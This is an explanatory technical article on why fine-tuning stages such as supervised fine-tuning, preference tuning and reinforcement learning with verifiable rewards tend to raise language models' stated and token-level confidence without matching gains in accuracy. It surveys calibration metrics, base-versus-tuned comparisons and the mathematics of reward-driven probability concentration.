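# Why fine-tuning tends to raise the confidence that language models state

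## Confidence, calibration and the stages of training

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text to produce a base model, then fine-tune it on smaller, more selective material until it answers questions and follows instructions. Fine-tuned models usually express more confidence in their answers than their base models do, often without a matching gain in accuracy. When accuracy lags, people who use that confidence to decide which answers to check will miss too many errors.

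### Three measures of confidence

Suppose someone asks a model whether the capital of Australia is (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne or (D) Perth, and the model picks Canberra. Researchers have three common ways of measuring its confidence, and in this invented example they give different numbers.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used a prompt that requested "your best guess, along with your confidence as a percentage". An answer such as "95%" is the model's *stated confidence*, which many papers call verbalized confidence. The model generates it as text, token by token, like the rest of the reply. A model can also state its confidence in words such as "probably", which researchers then have to convert into numbers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence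 in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) did this by asking annotators in seven languages what range of probabilities each phrase conveyed.

Someone with access to the model's output distribution can read off the *answer probability*, the probability that the distribution assigns to the answer given, instead of asking the model for its confidence. For multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D at the point where the answer begins and rescaled them to add up to one. B, for Canberra, might get 0.80. A free-form answer usually runs over several tokens, so their probabilities have to be combined. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) used the geometric mean, which does not shrink just because an answer is long. The paper also showed that the answer probability depends heavily on the text before the answer.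 Across five models and four datasets, the same answers averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

*Sampling agreement* can be measured without such access. The researcher asks the same question many times, with the randomness left on, and calculates how often the model gives its most common answer. If seven out of ten replies say Canberra, the sampling agreement is 0.7. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times, while Terranova and colleagues asked ten times. With free-form replies, the researcher must first group those that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, had another language model reduce each reply to a short standard answer.

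When a model answers immediately with a single letter, sampling agreement is an estimate of the answer probability, and the two converge with more samples. They can differ when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because different samples may then reach different letters. Stated confidence has no such mathematical link to either measure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with answer probability question by question in 30 models and found an average correlation of 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was also 25 to 60 percentage points higher than mean token probability on the same questions.

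Fine-tuning can even worsen calibration on one measure of confidence while improving it on another, so the claim that it makes models overconfident is incomplete unless the measure is specified. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 base and instruction-tuned models. The tuned models were generally worse calibrated than the base models on answer probability and sampling agreement, and better calibrated on stated confidence. Terranova and colleagues point to instruction-following as the reason for the improvement, and part of it may simply be that base models are poor at following a request for a percentage.

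### Scoring confidence against accuracy

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The most direct check is the *overconfidence gap*, mean confidence minus accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, a gap of +9 points. On easy tests, nearly all of them were underconfident, with a negative gap. The sign of the gap therefore depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on the model.

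Errors can also cancel in an average. A model that is 20 points too confident on half its answers and 20 points too cautious on the other half has a gap of zero. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents this by sorting the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averaging the absolute differences:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

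Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. The absolute value removes the sign, so an ECE of 10 points may mean too much confidence or too little. The result also depends on where the researcher draws the bins, as *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes. In Kim and Kang's comparison of stated and token confidence, however, changing the estimator moved the difference by less than 0.03. A more serious weakness is that confidence can have a low ECE without being informative. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE.

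*AUROC* measures what that system lacks. It is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so subtracting ten points from each leaves it unchanged, and it cannot detect uniform inflation.

The *Brier score* is sensitive to both faults. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. If a model's answers are right with probability p and it gives them confidence q, its expected score is

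$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The term p(1−p) does not depend on the model's stated confidence q, and (q−p)² is zero only when q equals p. A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

Take a model that answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and gives every answer the same confidence:

| Confidence given | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
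|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −10 points | 10 points | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 80% | +10 points | 10 points | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 95% | +25 points | 25 points | 0.27 | 0.5 |

If fine-tuning raises this model's stated confidence from 60% to 95% and leaves its accuracy at 70%, the gap between the two goes from −10 to +25 points and the Brier score worsens from 0.22 to about 0.27. But a rise from 60% to 75% improves calibration, because the model started out underconfident. Calibration ends up worse than it began only if confidence rises above 80%.

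Real models show both outcomes. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, mean stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4% while accuracy stayed at 82.2%, and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 33.0 to 8.5 points. On MMLU, a harder test of academic and professional subjects, stated confidence rose by a similar amount, from 48.2% to 91.8%. Accuracy went only from 64.1% to 68.4%, and the ECE increased from 16.6 to 23.7 points. The effect of higher stated confidence on calibration depended on how often the model was right.

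### What each stage of training optimises

Each stage of training has an objective, a quantity that the training procedure pushes up or down by adjusting the model's parameters. In *pretraining*, which produces the base model, that quantity is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and a large body of text:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here y_t is the token that actually comes next, and p_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ gave it, given all the preceding text. A token that got probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one that got 0.01 adds about 4.6. Minimising the loss is the same as maximising the probability of the text. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so over many texts the loss is lowest when the token probabilities match the real frequencies. This helps to explain why base models' answer probabilities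 are often well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports such calibration for six open models. But when someone on the web writes "I'm 90% sure", that stated confidence is just more text to predict, and the loss doesn't test whether such writers are right nine times in ten.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues training on example answers written by people or other models. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it uses the same loss as pretraining but leaves out the prompt tokens, so the model learns to produce answers and not questions. Lambert gives about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, and about a million for Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024. Stated confidence is part of the training target only if the examples contain it, and then only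 as wording to reproduce. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites results suggesting that the confidence figures models give reflect this kind of imitation and not their actual uncertainty.

*Preference tuning* replaces the example answers with comparisons. People, or models standing in for them, look at two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, which gives them a score for any new answer, and then use reinforcement learning: the model generates answers, and the procedure makes the high-scoring ones more probable. It maximises

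$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution π has moved from its starting point π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. It works on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Stated confidence can affect the outcome here if raters happen to like or dislike the sound of it. But there is no term that compares it with how often the answers are right.

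In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), an automatic check replaces the reward model. A program compares the answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and ordinary RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training maximises the expected number of passes. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the stated confidence is 55% or 99%, and a wrong answer earns nothing at either figure. A proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses the fact that the correctness term does not contain the stated confidence. Any incentive to state confidence honestly therefore has to come from an added term, which ordinary RLVR lacks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such term, which subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome from the reward.

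*Distillation* trains a student model to bring its output distribution close to a teacher's. The student may imitate the teacher's written answers, which is a form of SFT, or match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for it. The student also picks up the teacher's stated confidence, so if the teacher writes "95%", the student learns to write "95%", whether or not its own answers are correct that often.

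Developers combine these stages in various orders. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists SFT followed by preference optimisation, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning, among the common patterns. Recent pipelines are longer. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that starts with SFT, follows it with reinforcement learning over many subjects, then trains twelve specialist models and distils them into one. Many papers compare a base model with its released version and call the difference "instruction tuning", a term Lambert reserves for SFT. The released version has usually been through several stages, so the comparison can show that confidence rose but not which stage raised it.

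All these stages directly change the probabilities of answers, but in their ordinary forms none of them includes a term for higher stated confidence, or for more confidence than the model's accuracy warrants. Why, then, does confidence rise without a matching rise in accuracy?

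## How much confidence rises after fine-tuning

Researchers can measure the rise directly when a developer has released both the base model and the fine-tuned one. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models. In nearly all of these comparisons, the tuned model assigns more probability to its answers, and it usually states higher confidence too. The effect on calibration is less consistent. Answer probability becomes a worse guide to accuracy in most model pairs, but studies of stated confidence have conflicting results, largely because researchers question the models in different ways.

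### Stated confidence in nine comparisons

The example above used Proskurina and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on two benchmarks. They also tested the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and added a third benchmark, CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, then asked the model in a second prompt for the probability that this answer was correct. The tuned version stated more confidence than the base version in all nine comparisons, by 7 to 44 points and by 25 points on average. Accuracy rose by only 2.5 points on average, and half of that came from Mistral on CommonsenseQA.

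The effect on calibration was mixed. In the table, the gap is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, calculated from the paper's averages. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Benchmark | Gap, base → tuned | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | −31.0 → −21.2 | 35.3 → 22.8 | 6.9 → 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | −12.0 → −3.0 | 40.8 → 29.8 | 4.4 → 21.3 |
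| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | −57.8 → −43.5 | 59.1 → 47.0 | 1.6 → 12.7 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | −3.5 → +10.4 | 10.8 → 11.9 | 8.4 → 10.2 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | +25.3 → +31.8 | 36.6 → 35.4 | 1.2 → 22.3 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | −9.5 → +23.0 | 24.9 → 27.6 | 5.1 → 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | −33.0 → +8.2 | 33.0 → 8.5 | 8.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | −15.9 → +23.4 | 16.6 → 23.7 | 0.5 → 5.9 |
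| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | −24.0 → +15.2 | 24.0 → 15.9 | 7.7 → 11.5 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) of answer probability worsened in every row. The ECE of stated confidence improved in six rows, and in five of those the base model's stated confidence had been below its accuracy. Qwen's was still too low after tuning. On CommonsenseQA, it answered 82.5% of questions correctly but stated an average confidence of 39%. Llama's stated confidence went from below its accuracy to above it on all three benchmarks, but on two of them it ended closer to its accuracy than it had started.

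The sixth improvement, Mistral on MMLU, has a different cause. The base model was already overconfident by 25 points on average, and tuning widened that gap to 32. Before tuning, its ECE was larger than the gap because the model was underconfident in some bins and overconfident in others. After tuning, nearly all of the error was overconfidence, and ECE fell by 1.2 points.

The tuned Mistral and Llama models also stated about the same confidence on every benchmark. Their six average confidences lie between 90.4% and 93.8%, while their accuracy ranges from 59.7% to 83.4%. Llama stated slightly higher confidence on MMLU than on ARC-Easy, which is easier. A model that always states about 91% will look well calibrated on an easy benchmark and badly calibrated on a hard one, so these ECE figures partly reflect the choice of benchmark.

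### Rating the wrong options as well

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got a much worse result for stated percentages. They tested six model pairs from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. The ECE averaged 39 points for the base models and 61 for the tuned models in their normal chat format, and it rose after tuning in every pair. It also rose in every pair when the models chose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and when the researchers asked whether an answer was correct and measured the probability of the word "true".

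Much of the conflict with the table above comes from a difference in protocol. Proskurina and colleagues ask a model how confident it is in the answer it picked. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ask about each of the four options in turn, so three of every four ratings concern a wrong answer, and a perfectly calibrated model would average 25%. A model that picks the right option 70% of the time and states 90% confidence in every option would have an ECE of 20 points under the first protocol and 65 points under the second. Gemma 3 4B, the worst case in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' paper, had an ECE of 71 points. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model stated about 96% confidence on average, when only a quarter of the options were right.

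Asking about every option therefore tests whether a model will reject a wrong answer that someone gives it, which matters to people who want an answer checked. But a model can fail this test because it agrees too readily, even if it is no surer of the answers it chooses itself.

Scoring all four options has the reverse effect on answer probability. If the four probabilities add up to one, they average 25% in every model, so the overall gap is always zero. A model that assigns 95% to its pick and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 25 points on its picks, but only about half that over all four options. Tuning still raised the four-option ECE of answer probability in every pair, by 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 32 for Gemma 3 4B.

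Those two figures come from tuned models without their chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. Earlier comparisons had tested tuned models only with the template, so the template might have caused the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the tuned models both ways. Without the template, the ECE of answer probability was on average 13.1 points higher than in the base models, and the template added another 2.7. For stated percentages, the average ECE rose from 39 points in the base models to 55 in the tuned models without the template and 61 with it. The template raised this ECE in four pairs, made no difference to Gemma 3 4B, and lowered it from 65 to 51 for Llama 3.1 8B. On these measures, most of the change comes from the model's parameters. The template can add to it because models are more confident in answers that the format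 presents as their own.

### Where base models start

Zhang and colleagues asked each of 30 models how confident it was only in the answer it had given, and tuning still made calibration worse, so the four-option protocol cannot explain every bad result for stated confidence. Over eight classification tasks, the expected calibration error of stated confidence averaged 19.1 points for the base models and 28.7 for the tuned ones.

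The disagreement with Proskurina and colleagues most likely arises because the base models stated different levels of confidence. In the 30-model study, the smaller base models mostly rated their confidence at 8 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the nine comparisons, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence below 50% on every benchmark. A model that starts that low has room to rise before it becomes overconfident, but one that starts at 80% or more usually does not.

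The prompt strongly affects the base model's starting confidence. To keep the answer format consistent, Zhang and colleagues showed the base models two worked examples and gave the tuned models written instructions. Very high scores in the examples raised the models' own scores, and identical scores made them bunch together. A base model's stated confidence is thus partly a continuation of the numbers in its prompt, and a measured rise of 40 points could have been 10 with different examples.

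The level of confidence that tuned models state is therefore firmer evidence than the size of the increase, although prompts can change that level too. Zhang and colleagues found that adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to a prompt raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the answer probability.

### Answer probability and its exceptions

Answer probability is easier to compare because researchers can measure it in a base model without asking the model to assess itself. The finding also first became widely known through this measure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 for the claim that instruction tuning and preference tuning damage calibration even when accuracy improves. By the same account, the base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI did not release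 GPT-4's base version, so later researchers had to look for the pattern in open models.

Most of these studies compare models as the developers released them. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned the models themselves, using only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Gemma2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of two public instruction datasets and tested the results on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all six combinations. The smallest increase was from 4.1 to 5.3 points, for Mistral, and the largest was from 5.1 to 31.7, for Gemma. Accuracy improved by 0.8 to 4.6 points. The models also became more confident in Yoruba, with no change in accuracy, even though the tuning data contained no Yoruba, so the effect of SFT on confidence isn't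 limited to the kind of text in the training examples.

Results for the same models were more mixed on a second benchmark, MMLU-ProX, which covers 29 languages and offers up to ten options per question. Mistral's ECE fell from 15.0 points to about 13 after tuning on either dataset. Llama's probabilities became more spread out, and their entropy rose from 0.39 to 0.44 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other, but its ECE still got slightly worse.

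A similar rise appears in code generation, which is not multiple choice. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) measured models' confidence in programs that failed their tests. For OpenCoder, an open coding model, average confidence in failing programs rose from 0.869 in the base version to 0.922 in the tuned one, and entropy fell by half. DeepSeek-Coder's confidence in its failing programs also rose. The base and tuned versions may fail on different tasks, so the comparison is not between identical programs. But greater accuracy cannot justify the extra confidence, because every program compared was wrong.

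The clearest exceptions come from a narrower task. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, had models sort 500 commands to a voice assistant into 60 categories, such as setting an alarm. Expected calibration error (ECE) was higher after tuning in five of the eight pairs of base and tuned models. It was lower in the other three, falling from 17.3 points to 6.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 22.0 to 8.5 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 39.6 to 32.9 for Llama-3.1-8B.

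The measure is rough because it combines the probabilities of all the tokens in a label, which tends to make long labels look less certain than short ones. The base figures are still informative. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 39.6 points on voice commands, but its ECE on MMLU was half a point in Proskurina and colleagues' test. The familiar account that fine-tuning spoils a well-calibrated model therefore applies only to tasks on which the base model was well calibrated.

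### One model from pretraining to reinforcement learning

To find out when the rise happens, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed Llama-3.1-8B through the Tülu 3 recipe, whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage (SFT, then DPO, then RLVR). At every stage, the researchers asked the same 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They took the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and counted an answer as near-certain if that mean was at least 0.95. They measured only answer probability and did not ask the model how sure it was.

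| Stage | Near-certain errors | Near-certain right answers, share of all questions | Accuracy of near-certain answers | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 6.5% | 96% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 92% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 88% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 24.6% | 87% | 1.94 |

The accuracy column, calculated from the two before it, shows how often near-certain answers were right. The base model was near-certain on about 7% of the questions and the final model on 28%. Most of the added near-certain answers were right, but the accuracy of near-certain answers overall fell from 96%, about what their probability implied, to 87%. Someone who stopped checking answers above 0.95 would have missed about one error in every 24 unchecked answers with the base model and one in every seven with the final model.

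Which stage contributes most depends on the measure. DPO added the most near-certain errors (363), but SFT multiplied their number by the largest factor, about four, and caused the largest fall in first-token entropy. Some of the increase at DPO may be a delayed effect of SFT, because SFT could have raised many probabilities to just below the threshold for near-certainty, leaving DPO to raise them only slightly further. Each stage also starts from the model produced by the previous one, so we can't tell from this sequence what DPO or RLVR would have done to the base model directly.

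In a second lineage, from Mistral-7B to the chat model Zephyr, the entropy of the first token fell at both stages of fine-tuning, from 3.15 in the base model to 1.98 after SFT and 0.70 after DPO. Near-certain errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. They fell after SFT because the model answered in sentences of around ten tokens instead of three, and ordinary words with several plausible alternatives pulled the average probability below 0.95. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

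The base-model counts need caution because different tables in *The Alignment Paradox* give 63, 38 and 23 near-certain errors for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on the same set of questions. The final 852 is therefore about 14, 22 or 37 times as many. The paper's headline claim, that near-certain errors increase 10 to 35 times across five pairs of released models, relies on similarly small base counts. Its tables also conflict on accuracy. One shows the tuned Llama being right less often than the base model, while another shows it being right more often on both datasets. The increase from SFT to DPO to RLVR is more reliable because it does not depend on the base count.

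The chat template plays a larger role here than in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test. With the template, the tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B made 637, 924 and 1,630 near-certain errors. Without it they made 108, 378 and 864, compared with 18, 92 and 63 for the base models. Removing the template thus eliminates about half of the increase in Mistral and most of it in the other two, although *The Alignment Paradox* attributes the increase mainly to the parameters. The prompts also differed in that the base models saw two worked examples, while the tuned models saw none in the condition without a template. Both papers support the conclusion that a substantial rise remains without the template.

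Fine-tuning raised both answer probability and agreement between repeated samples. When the researchers took ten more samples for each near-certain error of the tuned models, 68% of the errors came back unchanged. The spread of meanings across repeated samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51, close to chance, in tuned models. Asking a tuned model again therefore does little to catch such errors.

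Stated confidence can keep rising in models that have already been through these stages. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, further trained two already tuned models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, using two forms of on-policy distillation, on science questions and on the use of software tools. Mean stated confidence rose in all eight cases, but the overconfidence gap shrank in each because accuracy rose faster. On science questions, one of the methods raised Qwen's stated confidence from 90% to 94% and its accuracy from 31% to 81%.

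### Frontier models in 2026

The base versions of the leading commercial models aren't public, so outside researchers can measure these models' confidence after fine-tuning but not how much it rose. All of these measurements are of stated confidence, and they vary a good deal by task.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a September 2026 audit of models that answer questions as agents, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, so a user could hardly use those numbers to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident in the one with buried evidence.

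The same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost no gap on another task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its mean stated confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was 5.7 points underconfident. Both were tested in July. Most of the models tested in June were overconfident, by as much as 29 points for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which stated 87.5% confidence and was right 58.3% of the time. The three exceptions, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, understated their accuracy by 3 to 7 points.

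Difficulty may explain part of the contrast between the two tasks, since Michael and colleagues found that overconfidence is greatest on hard tests. But the audit and the portrait test also differ in format and subject, and neither isolates the effect of difficulty.

Another exception is Claude Opus 4.6, which stated less confidence than its accuracy warranted on all four types of question in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private set of multiple-choice questions. It also had the best Brier score, 0.103. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, and its stated probabilities clustered near 25% or above 80%. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, so the improvement between June and July in the portrait test may not be a general trend.

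In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability of success for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its forecasts ranked the conjectures clearly better than chance (AUROC 0.714), even though it had screened out those it rated less likely to be solved. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high overall.

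### What released models leave open

None of these frontier results identifies a cause. Claude Opus 4.6 may understate its confidence because Anthropic deliberately trained it to, because other training had that side effect, or because the questions were easier for it than they looked. Mostly, only the developers know what went into the training. The open model pairs present the same difficulty, since their developers have usually described only part of the training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the training details needed to explain why a particular version's confidence had changed.

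The published checkpoints of Tülu 3 remove some of this uncertainty, but its training stages differ in both data and objective. If confidence rises between SFT and DPO, the cause could be the preference objective, the new prompts, the style of the preferred answers or more training. Separating these causes requires experiments that train the same starting model by several methods on the same questions.

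## The view that optimising for reward concentrates probability

One explanation for the rise is that the later training stages have a different objective. In pretraining and SFT, a model lowers its loss by matching each continuation's probability to its frequency in the training text. In preference tuning and RLVR, it scores best by always giving the answer with the highest expected reward, even if the next-best answer's is only slightly lower. On this view, reward training pushes the top answer's probability towards 100% whether or not the model has learnt anything new.

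### Matching a distribution or choosing the best answer

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, contrast two ways of treating a language model. A generative model should capture a whole distribution of texts, while a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions, should choose the best action. Expected reward is the average of the rewards of all possible answers, weighted by the model's probabilities. This average is highest when all the weight is on the largest reward, so the optimal policy gives probability 1 to the best answer, or divides it among answers that tie for best. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a flawless reward and perfect exploration. They add that when the distribution collapses, people can no longer use it to measure the model's uncertainty.

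Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that SFT favours calibration because it trains the model to match the data. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, instead weight each update by the *advantage*, which is how much better a response scored than expected. Over many updates, even a slight advantage can make a response nearly certain. When they tried SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data, the results matched what this account predicts.

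Optimising for reward makes a model overconfident on questions where it can't tell which answer is correct. Suppose that a group of questions look alike to the model, and that answer A is right for 60% of them and B for the other 40%. The model has to treat them all the same way, so A has an expected reward of 0.6 and B of 0.4. The best policy always picks A, so the model gives 100% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) calls overconfidence a structural consequence of RLVR, based on a proof that the optimum puts all probability on one correct response. That overstates the case, since any split among several correct responses earns full reward, and giving 100% to a correct answer isn't overconfident.

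### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers usually restrain this tendency with the KL penalty described earlier, which charges the model for moving away from its starting point. For a single prompt, with π₀ for the model before training, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The probabilities must add up to one. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

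$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

The terms β and λ are the same for every answer, so they only affect the constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this result and calls it an exponential tilt of the original policy. The formula predates language models; physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory and earlier reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

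With two answers, Z cancels and only the odds matter:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

If the model in the example starts out perfectly calibrated, with 60% on A and 40% on B, the odds of A are 1.5. The rewards differ by 0.2. With β at 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and A rises to about 92%. With β at 0.05, the factor is e⁴, or about 55, and A rises to about 99%.

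| β | Probability of A | Expected reward of a sampled answer | Probability of A minus its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 0.520 | 0 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.529 | +5 points |
| 0.1 | 92% | 0.583 | +32 points |
| 0.05 | 99% | 0.598 | +39 points |
| No penalty | 100% | 0.600 | +40 points |

The third column shows why training moves in this direction. A model that samples A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is right in only 52% of cases, because it often gives the less likely answer. Always giving A raises that to 60%. But someone who was already taking the model's most likely answer gains no accuracy, and loses the information that B had a 40% chance.

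No value of β is right for every question. If the model had started at 50% for each answer, a β of about 0.49 would have brought it to 60%, but the same β takes the calibrated model from 60% to 69%. The penalty depends on the distance from the starting model, which doesn't measure how often A is right.

Korbak and colleagues say the penalty preserves the original model's variety. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reply that the objective "by construction" reduces diversity, whatever algorithm optimises it. The arithmetic above supports both claims, since the result depends on the size of β relative to the differences in reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity more specifically to maximising expected reward. It proposes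 dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that the best policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. In the example, this would give A a probability of 60% and B 40%. Training on rewards therefore need not destroy calibration, although maximising average reward tends to.

The formula also assumes that the model can represent any distribution, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers what happens when it can't. With a pass-or-fail reward and a small β, the ideal result is close to the original distribution with the failing outputs removed. A real network may be unable to reproduce that distribution, but it can put nearly all its probability on one passing output. Because β is small, a gain in the pass rate outweighs any loss of variety, so the paper predicts that training will drift towards that output.

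### Entropy collapse

Researchers track this concentration using entropy, −Σ p log p. In the two-answer example, entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.29 as the probability of A rises from 60% to 92%, and to 0.07 at 99%. In RLVR, the average entropy of the model's next-token distribution often drops early in training and then stays near zero. *SCARL* (2026) describes this *entropy collapse* as well documented and summarises the standard theory, in which entropy falls when high-probability tokens also have high advantage.

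Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) work through the process for GRPO in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. The algorithm samples a group of responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If a response scores above average, training raises the probability of its tokens and lowers that of the alternatives the model didn't sample. Likely tokens appear in more samples, so they get most of the increases. If a response scores below average, training does the reverse, which usually takes probability away from likely tokens.

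Jin and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, without the tokens from either above-average or below-average responses. The model's entropy was about 0.37 before training. Ordinary GRPO, which uses both, lowered it to 0.018. Leaving out the below-average responses lowered it to 0.015, while leaving out the above-average ones raised it to 0.88.

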